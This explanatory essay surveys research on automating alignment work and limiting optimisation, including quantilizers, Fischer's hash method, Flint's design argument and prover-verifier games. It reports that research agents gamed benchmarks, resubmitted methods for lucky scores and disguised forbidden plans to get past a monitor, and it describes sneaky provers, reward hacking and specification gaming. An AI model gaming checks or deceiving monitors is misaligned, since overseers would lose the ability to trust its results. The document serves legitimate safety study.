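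Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Two Anthropic projects have given parts of this work to agents. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduces a model's safety failures by fine-tuning it, or training it further. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that agents did better than human researchers at training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

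*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an experiment in which agents tried to reduce ten alignment failures, one at a time. For each failure, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks, and another benchmark served as a held-out test.

| Failure | Behaviour to reduce | What was new in the held-out test |
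|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | New questions and repeated pushback |
| Jailbreaks | Obeying a disguised harmful request | A different kind of disguise |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in data | The model was using tools |
| Power seeking | Harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | Different games |
| Deception | Saying something it knows is false when under pressure | Different incentives to deceive |
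| Hallucination | Making claims that a source does not support | Checking summaries |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group affect what it writes | Two-person scenes and new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or misusing personal information | Cases under European data-protection law |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a proxy instead of doing what the user wants | Text-adventure games |
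| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | Science questions |

For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model with two to seven billion parameters. Before each experiment, an agent wrote a short paper describing its method and could not revise the paper after seeing the results. A language model monitor compared the paper with the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model's answers. Each approved method got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor. A separate evaluator then scored the trained model, and the operating system blocked the agents from reading the held-out data.

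If a model scored b on a benchmark before training and s afterwards, and a perfect score is 1, the method closed a fraction

c = (s − b) / (1 − b)

of the gap. A rise from 0.5 to 0.8 closes 0.6 of it. The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions over n benchmarks:

(c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ)^(1/n)

Fractions of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give a score of about 0.43, although their ordinary average is 0.63. If any benchmark shows no improvement, the overall score is zero, so an agent could not succeed by doing well on one benchmark and neglecting the rest.

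### What the held-out checks found

For all ten failures, the top method on the agents' leaderboard beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. Chen and colleagues then used that benchmark to choose one of the leading methods for each failure and tested it in two more ways. The chosen methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also beat the untrained model in almost all tests with Petri, a tool in which one language model invents conversations to provoke bad behaviour and another scores the result. Because the researchers did not use Petri to choose the methods, its results are the better evidence that the improvements extend beyond the benchmarks, although those results still depend on a language model's judgement of what counts as bad behaviour.

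A team that optimised only one benchmark did much worse. On prompt injection, its winning method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on that benchmark but only 2.0 per cent on a second, and it left the model worse than before training on a third. Three larger teams each optimised a different jailbreak benchmark, and their winning methods also hardly improved results on the other benchmarks.

A model can easily resist jailbreaks by refusing almost everything, so the jailbreak teams' methods also had to leave the model willing to answer harmless requests. On one benchmark, methods that failed this requirement closed 80.1 per cent of the gap, compared with 28.6 per cent for those that passed. Without the requirement, the search would have favoured the methods that failed it. The worst of the rejected models complied with only 6 per cent of harmless requests.

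Higher scores were also a weaker sign of better behaviour towards the top of the leaderboard. For deception, Petri's rating of bad behaviour fell from 8.1 out of 10 for a method near the bottom to 5.4 for one near the middle, but was 5.7 for the winner. Chen and colleagues examined only four methods for each of two failures, too few to tell whether improvement had stopped or only slowed.

The test for damage to other abilities was weak. It measured general knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following, and a method failed only if its 95 per cent confidence interval on one of these lay entirely below the original model's. On 200 test questions, a score usually had to fall by 11 to 13 percentage points for the method to fail. Instruction-following got worse in all ten chosen models, and in five of them it fell by 9.5 to 12 points. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*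 says the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities", which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports.

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score. In ten, it built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the monitor. Some attempts involved more than one of these. Only one of the 39 attempts reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked. These counts include only the cheating that the monitors detected.

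In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours making training data to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. The resulting model scored 65 per cent on a Petri audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. But the agent was optimising the model's Petri score directly, so Petri was no longer an independent check.

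### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods. The participants had up to eight hours for each idea and produced 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures. After an average of 6.4 hours, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. For deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the participants closed 20 per cent.

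Chen and colleagues do not call this a direct comparison, because the researchers had to submit their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could revise theirs after every score. This was a serious handicap for the researchers because, under the geometric mean, an idea that worked on two benchmarks but slightly worsened a third scored zero, and its author could not fix it. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so luck inflated it. Researchers at leading AI companies might also have proposed better ideas.

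The best human and agent ideas for reducing deception were very similar. Both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gave to a neutral question. The agent added pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one. A model that contradicted every statement would get half of these wrong, so the model being trained had to learn to tell true statements from false ones. An expert can understand and criticise this reasoning without being able to read the resulting model.

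Thirty runs that each started from a researcher's idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. However, people had already specified much of the problem. They chose the failures and benchmarks, and inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each benchmark before accepting it. The study shows that agents can find good training methods once people have turned a goal into reliable scores.

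### Two research questions without a metric

Kirgis and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 on problems that had no such scores. They gave an agent the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, along with six days, $3,000 of model usage and additional computing for experiments. The agent could not find the papers' answers online. The researchers who wrote the papers had spent months on the same questions, and they reviewed what the agent wrote.

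One question was whether researchers can break down a language model's personality into separate traits and control each by changing the model's weights. For the other, the agent had to design an alarm for models that make predictions from tables of data. The alarm had to sound when changes in the data made a model less accurate, but not when the changes were harmless. The method also had to depend on a property specific to these models.

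The agents reviewed the literature, fixed problems with rented graphics processors, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People intervened to work around a fault in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing, but the agents did all the research engineering. The original authors rejected both papers, giving the one on personality a score of 2 out of 6 and the one on the alarm a score of 1.

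### What the expert reviewers noticed

The alarm paper reported that its method beat two published ones on artificially altered data, which would have looked good on a leaderboard. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original study, pointed out that the method either repeated earlier work or used a fraction of it, depending on which of two inconsistent descriptions was right. The agent had also compared the method with its own version of a competing one, although the original code was public. On data with real changes, the method's score fell from 0.76 to 0.60, where guessing scores 0.5, and the paper did not compare it with the competing methods on that data.

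The agent had tried several signals from inside the models, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Nguyen called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The conclusion would not follow even if every experiment were correct. The agent had also replaced the original request with an easier one by recommending an alarm that did not depend on anything special about these models.

David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, questioned its main measurement. The agent trained a model on text typical of a trait, then counted words typical of that trait in the model's output. The count could rise because the model had learned the vocabulary, without any broader change in personality. He also objected that the agent had picked five traits by hand, and that its results did not extend to ten. Part of the problem with both papers was that the agent had chosen poor evidence, and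 a score based on that evidence would not reveal the poor choice.

Language models that reviewed the drafts found many of the same faults. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, but the agents added caveats instead of starting again. The personality agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The alarm agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and never resumed looking for a new one. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Both also exceeded the conference's page limit, which a simple automatic check would have caught.

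Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm task with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software and saw most of the same problems. But two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Some of the study's designers are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves without limit. The team discloses this and has published the reviews. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had restricted its ability to do advanced AI research.

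Claude Opus 4.8 did well in one study and badly in the other, so the choice of model alone doesn't explain the difference. Chen's agents got a score after each half-hour of training, and a higher score usually meant progress. Kirgis's agents had to decide for themselves what would count as progress, and they had no score to help them notice a bad choice.

### Christiano's argument about inaccessible information

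Some research questions are harder still, because even an expert cannot check the answer. *Inaccessible Information* (Christiano, 2020) gives the example of a model that predicts what a person, Alice, will say next. Training can compare its predictions with what she says. The model may represent her thoughts to make those predictions, but nobody can directly check its answer to "What is Alice thinking?" *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* (Flint) gives a similar example of a model that predicts planetary motion in a world without Newtonian mechanics.

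Suppose developers train a system to answer such questions by rewarding answers that people find convincing. Training could produce a system that reports what it knows, or one that predicts which answers people will accept. Both get the same reward when people can recognise the truth, but if people are wrong about 20 of 1,000 questions, the truthful system loses reward on those 20 and the other does not. Training therefore gives the truthful system no advantage, and people's mistakes favour the other one. The two systems may differ only where nobody has checked, like the equally accurate models that behaved differently on altered images.

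This does not prove that training will produce the second system. A model trained on questions people can check may also answer truthfully when they can't check, just as a model trained to predict the next day may also learn to predict the next month. Christiano argues that people cannot tell from the rewards alone which system training has produced.

Nobody can look up what a language model believes, so Chen's deception test treats the model's answer to a neutral question as its belief and checks whether the model gives the same answer under pressure. A model that told the same lie both times would pass. The models in the study were small and the facts were simple, so their neutral answers probably reflected their beliefs fairly well. Neutral answers would be less reliable for a more capable model that had learned to recognise the test.

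*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar worry to research itself. It argues that even agents with no wish to sabotage their work could produce a convincing safety assessment containing serious errors that neither the agents nor people notice, leaving developers confident in an unsafe system. Chen and colleagues avoided most of this problem by choosing failures that already had benchmarks, and they say their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

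Kirgis's experiments give only weak evidence about Christiano's argument. The agents did not persuade their reviewers of anything false, and they abandoned attractive claims when the evidence went against them. But the reviewers were unusually well prepared, and the papers were bad enough to reject fairly easily. A better test would need convincing papers and a way to find out later whether their claims are true.

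### Drexler's bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler instead described AI development as many tasks, such as collecting data, proposing designs and testing them, which developers can automate one by one. Each automated service delivers a particular result with limited time and resources. He argued that together these services could speed up AI research enormously without any single system pursuing its own long-term goals. People would decide what to develop and could use some services to check others.

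In Chen's study, separate agents searched the literature, proposed methods and monitored the code, while another program did the scoring. The agents began each attempt in a fresh session, with only notes from earlier ones, and stopped after at most 48 hours. This arrangement produced useful training methods, which supports Drexler's claim that AI research can advance without one agent controlling the whole process.

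But limits on time and resources did not make the agents follow the intent of their instructions. Some tried to deceive the monitor, even though each had a narrow task and nothing obvious to gain beyond a better score. Dividing up the work also helps only if people can specify what each service should deliver. Kirgis's agents had limited resources too, and could do most of the separate tasks, but nobody had a checkable definition of a good answer to the research question.

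Christiano and Drexler may each be right about a different part of AI research, because Christiano's problem arises when people cannot check a result and Drexler's services work best when they can. A company could use agents to reduce known failures, as Chen and colleagues did, while relying on experts to choose the questions and judge unfamiliar evidence. It would still have to decide which problems have results that people can check, and a benchmark can make a problem's results look easier to check than they are.

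The services also produce models that remain in use after the work ends. Chen and colleagues warn that reducing one failure can worsen another, which is why Claude Sonnet 5 had to address all ten together. The weak capability check also allows losses to accumulate. If three services improved the same model in turn, and each compared its result only with the model it received, each could lower instruction-following by ten points and still pass, leaving the final model 30 points worse.

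## Limiting the search and requiring readable designs

In Chen's deception experiment, higher scores were a less reliable sign of better behaviour near the top of the leaderboard. One response is to limit how hard a tool searches, so that it returns a good design instead of the highest-scoring one it can find. Another is to require designs that people can understand. Guaranteed Safe AI does neither and relies instead on a proof about a design that may be unreadable.

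### Choosing at random from the best few per cent

In 2016 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presented a system called a quantilizer. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), it ranks the available options by expected score and picks one at random from the top few per cent. A quantilizer needs a base distribution, which specifies how common each option is. For a design tool, this could be the designs that experienced engineers would produce, weighted by how likely they are to produce each. If q is the fraction that the tool keeps, then at q = 1 the tool just imitates the engineers, and at q close to zero it does an ordinary search for the maximum.

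*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which searching for the highest score goes wrong. A language model can give one of three answers. Each answer's score is a weighted average of its true quality (60 per cent) and an irrelevant feature (40 per cent) that is strongest in answer C.

| Answer | Share of the base | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
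| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Someone who checked a few typical answers would see mostly A and B, which the score ranks correctly. But a search for the highest score always returns C, the worst of the three. A quantilizer that picks at random from the top-scoring 10 per cent of answers returns C only a fifth of the time, because C makes up 2 of those 10 percentage points and A makes up the other 8.

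| What the tool keeps | Returns A | Returns B | Returns C | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.74 |
| Best 50% | 96% | 0% | 4% | 0.88 |
| Best 10% | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0.80 |
| Best 5% | 60% | 0% | 40% | 0.70 |
| Best 2%, or only the top answer | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.40 |

Some selection improves on the base, but keeping only the best 5 per cent is already worse than no selection. Users would not have this table, because working out the last column requires knowing the true quality of every answer.

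### The limit on hidden harm

A quantilizer's main advantage is a guarantee that holds even when nobody knows what is wrong with the score. Let γ(d) be the probability of design d in the base, and P(d) the probability that the quantilizer returns it. The tool discards all but a fraction q of the base and scales up what remains by 1/q, so for every design

P(d) ≤ γ(d) / q

Now let h(d) be the harm a design would do, which may be zero but not negative. Multiplying both sides by h(d) and adding up over all designs gives

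Σ P(d)h(d) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(d)h(d)

The left side is the expected harm from the quantilizer, and the sum on the right is the expected harm from the base. Choosing from the best 10 per cent can therefore multiply the expected harm by at most 10, and choosing from the best 1 per cent by at most 100.

Suppose 1 in 100,000 of the engineers' designs has a hidden fault that the score does not measure. With q at 1 per cent, at most 1 in 1,000 of the chosen designs has the fault. This worst case occurs only if every faulty design scores in the top 1 per cent. If the fault is unrelated to the score, the rate stays at 1 in 100,000. An unrestricted search has no such limit, and if the highest-scoring design is faulty, the search will return that design every time.

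*Embedded Agency* (2019), an introduction to problems in the theory of intelligent agents, compares this to picking from a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. A random pick is very likely safe, even though nobody has examined the apples.

Taylor also proved that no other method gets a higher expected score with the same guarantee. The proof assumes, as *Explained simply quantilizers* puts it, that the user knows only that the base keeps the harm within some limit. All the harm might then come from a single design. To keep the harm within 1/q times the base level whichever design that is, a method can never return any design more than 1/q times as often as the base does. A quantilizer gets the highest expected score under this rule because it gives the highest-scoring designs as much probability as the rule allows.

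A simpler method is to generate N designs from the base and take the best. *Explained simply quantilizers* describes this as almost as good. A similar limit applies, because a particular design is at most N times as likely to appear among N independent draws as in one. The best of 100 draws therefore has at most 100 times the expected harm of a single draw. The limit does not cover evolutionary algorithms or Bayesian optimisation, which use early results to move towards designs that the base would hardly ever produce.

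### What the limit costs

The guarantee gets weaker much faster than the score improves. If scores in the base follow a normal distribution, the average scores are:

| Fraction kept | Average score above the base average | Greatest possible increase in harm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8 standard deviations | 2 times |
| 10% | 1.8 standard deviations | 10 times |
| 1% | 2.7 standard deviations | 100 times |
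| 0.1% | 3.4 standard deviations | 1,000 times |

Going from the best 1 per cent to the best 0.1 per cent adds only 0.7 standard deviations to the average score but allows ten times as much harm. This favours stopping early when a fairly good design will do, but stopping early is a serious loss when the aim is to find something new. An antenna expert would be unlikely to draw the bent wire that NASA flew on ST5. If one expert design in a billion looked like it, a quantilizer with q at 1 per cent would return such a shape with a probability of at most one in ten million.

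The limit also weakens when a tool makes many choices in a row. Suppose a coding agent makes 17 choices, each from the best half of its options. Each choice can double the probability of a bad option, so a particular sequence can become 2¹⁷, or about 131,000, times as likely. The guarantee then can't rule out a harmful sequence with a base rate of 1 in 100,000. If the harms from individual choices simply add up, the total is still at most twice the base level, but harm can also come from the combination. For example, a trading program might buy or sell one share a minute while another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and eventually runs the record as software. No single trade would matter, but the sequence could encode a destructive program that random trades would almost never produce.

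The tool can avoid this by choosing among complete plans instead of making one choice at a time. This restores the original limit, but the tool then has to generate and score many complete plans, and its average score will be lower.

### Finding a base that people can trust

The guarantee is relative to the tool's base, so it offers little protection if the base is bad. If 2 per cent of the base designs exploit the evaluator and score highest, a quantilizer that keeps the top-scoring 1 per cent will return only those exploits. *Embedded Agency* leaves open how to estimate the base's expected error or choose an acceptable level of risk.

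Engineers rarely have thousands of human designs for the same problem. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests sampling from a generative model, which learns to produce examples like those in its training data. A language model trained on human code could serve as a base for programs. But the model may itself tend to exploit flaws in a specification. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) reports that every model tested exploited its specification at non-negligible rates in most of the eight settings, and that training models to reason by reinforcement learning substantially increased the rate. The models best at producing designs may therefore be the least suitable as a base.

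Imitation also goes wrong where examples are scarce. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) examines systems that developers penalise for straying from a learned imitation of a trusted person. When the examples don't show whether the person would take an unusual action, the imitation gives that action some probability, even if the person would never take it. According to the paper, this in effect teaches the system "Don't do anything [that you know] I would never do".

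The paper's remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which considers several explanations of the person's behaviour and allows an action only to the extent that every plausible explanation allows it. The rule becomes "Don't do anything I might never do", and the imitator asks for help when it is unsure. In an extreme case it would rule out every action, which is the safer failure for a design tool because the user would know that it had returned nothing.

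### Tests in games and robot control

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilizers on three games. In each, he gave the system a flawed score and recordings of people playing:

- In a driving game, the score rewarded being far to the right, so a system that maximised it sat on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish.
- A simulated hopping robot was supposed to move forward but earned its score by leaning forward, so it leaned until it fell over.
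- A pinball player could trap the ball between two bumpers and collect points indefinitely, which Carey counted as cheating.

The quantilizers imitated only the recordings with the highest scores. Measured by what Carey wanted, they did better than the maximisers in all three games. Compared with a system that imitated all the recordings, they did substantially better with the hopping robot when they kept the best 1 per cent, but somewhat worse in the other two games. Carey points out that a real quantilizer has only samples from its base and learns to imitate them imperfectly, so its performance can fall below the theoretical guarantee.

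Carey also shows that the guarantee depends on what kind of error the score makes. It holds when the score leaves out harms, or leaves out benefits of limited size. If the omitted benefits can be unlimited, they can offset large harms in the average, so the base looks safer than it is. Suppose half the designs have a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half a hidden harm of 100. The average hidden effect is zero, but if the harmful designs have the higher scores, a quantilizer that keeps the top-scoring half will return only those. When the score can overestimate a design by no more than a fixed amount but can underestimate it without limit, Carey finds that either plain imitation or plain maximising gives a better guarantee than a quantilizer.

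*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests a related method on models that control robots from camera images and instructions. The model generates 75 candidate actions, a second model scores them, and the robot usually takes the highest-scoring one. As the number of candidates grows, the one chosen is more likely to have a score that is too high. The researchers instead chose a candidate at random, giving those with higher scores a better chance. Without selection, the robots completed 43.8 per cent of tasks safely. Some settings of the random method raised this by 8 or 9 percentage points, but the most random setting lost most of the gain. No single setting was best for both safety and task completion across every type of scoring error, and the researchers describe the benefit as modest.

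### Satisfactory outputs from an untrusted optimiser

Using a quantilizer assumes that the tool follows its instructions and only the score is flawed. Fischer (2024), in *How to safely use an optimizer*, considers a tool that may be pursuing a goal of its own. Such a tool might respond to a request for a protein or a computer program with one that meets the request and also serves its own goal. Fischer proposes preventing this by leaving the tool almost no choice about which satisfactory output it returns.

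Let S be the set of outputs that satisfy the user, and D the dangerous ones among them. Fischer assumes that D is far smaller than S, because an output that also serves a second purpose should be rare. The user picks a whole number m between the sizes of the two sets, then randomly chooses a hash function, which assigns each possible output a number from 0 to m − 1. The tool may return only an output whose number is 0. Each output has a 1 in m chance of qualifying, so

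- the expected number of satisfactory outputs left is |S| / m;
- the chance that any dangerous output is left is at most |D| / m.

Suppose there are 10¹² satisfactory outputs, 1,000 of them dangerous, and the user sets m to 10⁹. About 1,000 satisfactory outputs should qualify, and the chance that any of them is dangerous is at most one in a million. The user can check the returned output by testing it against the original requirement and computing its hash, without understanding how it works. If m is close to the size of S, roughly one output qualifies, and the method amounts to picking a satisfactory output at random. Fischer notes that this is approximately a quantilizer whose base distribution gives every output equal probability.

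The method makes the search harder. A tool that found satisfactory outputs by trial and error and could not exploit the hash function would need about a billion of them before one qualified. The user also has to choose m without knowing the size of either set. If the tool returns nothing, lowering m is risky, because the tool may be withholding an acceptable answer until a dangerous one qualifies. Fischer suggests comparing the answers of several different tools and describes the method as a last resort.

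In the comments on *How to safely use an optimizer*, the writer Gwern objected that dangerous outputs may be common. He imagined asking the tool for a plan to cure cancer and getting one that involves renting computers and storing results in a database. The tool has no hidden purpose, but the plan never mentions changing the database's default password, so outsiders steal a copy of the tool and remove its safety restrictions. Most plans would contain some such omission unless someone had worked hard to avoid it, and picking at random among them would not help.

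Fischer replied that ordinary security problems are easier to manage than a hostile and very capable optimiser, and that users could keep the tool off the internet. He agreed that the method suits only goals where most satisfactory outputs are safe, and thinks this is true of every method that limits optimisation. The method might suit a request for a compiler, because back doors that rely on obscure bugs should be rare among programs that compile code correctly.

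Gwern's objection applies to many of the faults in earlier sections. Thompson's score did not require circuits to work at other temperatures, and probably few of the high-scoring circuits would have done so. A random choice among them would usually have been sensitive to temperature too. Limiting the search protects against rare faults that a stronger search would find, but when most passing designs share a fault, someone still has to add the missing requirement.

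### Construction and factorisation

Alex Flint, who wrote the reply to Christiano mentioned earlier, argues that the problem is search itself. He distinguishes search, in which a program tries many candidates and keeps whatever scores well, from design, in which people build something from materials they understand. In his account, a designer alternates between construction, which is putting pieces together to do a job, and factorisation, which is reorganising the result into parts whose descriptions are short enough to remember and accurate enough to rely on.

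A programmer might write 100 lines of code that repeatedly check whether a server has finished a task. Once the code works, the programmer moves it into a separate function described as "wait for the task, and give up after a minute". Anyone who uses the function can then ignore the 100 lines. Flint calls a part together with such a description an abstraction layer. A design is comprehensible if it consists of comprehensible parts joined by a limited amount of extra material. A person can then check the whole design one level at a time, without holding much of it in mind at once.

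Flint worked on a small program for about five hours, stopping every ten minutes to write down what he was doing. He mostly followed methods he already knew, and little of the work felt like searching. When a server returned an error code that normally means the user lacks permission, he spent some time trying to fix this before discovering that the server also used the code for projects that did not exist yet. His description of that part had been wrong, and he found out by building something that relied on it. While writing the program, he also settled details of what it should do, so building it helped him complete the specification.

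A search won't necessarily produce a factorised design, because a tangled design can score as well as an orderly one. Flint adds that most possible designs are tangled, so a search that ignores comprehensibility will usually return one of those. His example is a neural network trained to sort whole numbers in a setting where one mistake would be fatal. However many tests it passed, he would want to take it apart and understand each piece before using it, because there are always longer lists and larger numbers that nobody has tried. According to Flint, America's Federal Aviation Administration similarly relies on an aircraft manufacturer's account of how each subsystem works, as well as on flight tests.

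Readers disputed the sorting example. One said that after several million tests on realistic inputs he would trust the network more than a person doing the same job, and that nobody should build a system in which a single sorting error is fatal. Another said that people can trust a program without understanding it if it has a formal proof of correctness. Flint agreed that his example was extreme but replied that people will want some properties of advanced AI systems to hold at every step, and that tests alone cannot establish this. The objection about proofs is stronger where someone can write a complete specification, as they can for sorting. A proof helps less with an aircraft, because understanding the parts can reveal a requirement that the specification left out.

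### Whether design can compete with search

The main objection to Flint's proposal is that search works better. Nobody knows how to write by hand a program that tells cats from dogs, but a search over neural networks finds one easily. Christiano agreed that design has succeeded in other fields, but said that in AI, search was far outperforming it. Another reader summarised the history of AI as a long and mostly unsuccessful attempt to build sophisticated systems without search, which ended when researchers began to search on a very large scale.

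Flint replies that search has had an unfair advantage. Computers have automated it, so it improves as computing power grows, while design is still limited by the speed of human thought. He wants researchers to automate design as well, so that a computer produces a design and its explanation together. He does not claim to know how, and considers factorisation the more mysterious half. He also accepts mixtures of search and design, such as the self-driving cars of the time, which used search for perception and parts of planning, while people designed much of the rest.

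Some tasks may not allow a comprehensible design. One reader's example was turning a picture of a horse into a picture of a zebra, which may require more detailed information about both animals than a person can take in at once. Someone could understand every small part of such a program and still not follow the whole. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, is more optimistic about models that make predictions from data. She argues that many models are usually almost equally accurate on a limited set of data, and that at least one of them is likely to be simple enough to read. Rudin therefore sees an opportunity to ask for a readable model in the same abundance that D'Amour and colleagues considered a danger. Her group finds short lists of "if … then" rules, which are harder to optimise than neural networks.

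Coding tools have made part of Flint's idea more practical since he proposed it in 2020. AlphaEvolve works by search, but the scheduling rule it found for Google's data centres was a formula that engineers could read. Language models also tend to name and comment their functions as human programmers do. But comments help only if they are true, and the agents that translated Bun wrote long ones to justify bad workarounds.

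Adding an explanation afterwards may not help either. Flint describes neural networks for medical diagnosis that researchers had trained to behave like a decision tree, so that doctors could read the tree instead. On one task, the tree and the network agreed in about 85 to 90 per cent of test cases. In the rest, they gave opposite answers, and those are the cases where a doctor would most need an explanation.

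A tool could instead search for a design and its explanation at the same time, but Christiano warned that this might be no safer. The design would still work because it had passed an evaluation, and the explanation would play no part in that. Flint agreed, since whether an explanation is true would also be inaccessible information. He thinks a tool must build the design and explanation together, piece by piece.

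### Training models to write solutions that people can check

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Yining Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tested a way to make explanations easier to check. They trained a large language model, the prover, to solve school mathematics problems, and a smaller model, the verifier, to judge whether its solutions were correct. The prover earned rewards for getting the verifier to accept correct solutions when its role was "helpful" and wrong ones when its role was "sneaky". The verifier then trained on both kinds of solution, which made it harder to fool in the next round.

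The researchers also asked people to judge solutions in a limited time. As training went on, people became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although only the small model had taken part in the training. They became less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, so the training produced more effective deceptions as well as clearer arguments. A developer would release only the helpful version, but would have to be sure that the model stayed in that role.

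Training for readability also reduced accuracy. A model trained only to get the right answer solved more problems than the helpful prover, but people made more mistakes in checking its work. The researchers call the helpful prover's lower accuracy a "legibility tax". A company that compares models only by their scores would choose the one whose solutions are harder to check.

The researchers used problems with known answers because they needed those answers to reward the prover and train the verifier. If nobody had known the right answer, as with Christiano's question about what Alice is thinking, they could not have told a helpful solution from a sneaky one. The solutions were also short enough for a person to read in full. A codebase of a million lines would need a clear explanation of each part and an accurate account of how the parts fit together, the factorisation that Flint did not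 know how to automate.
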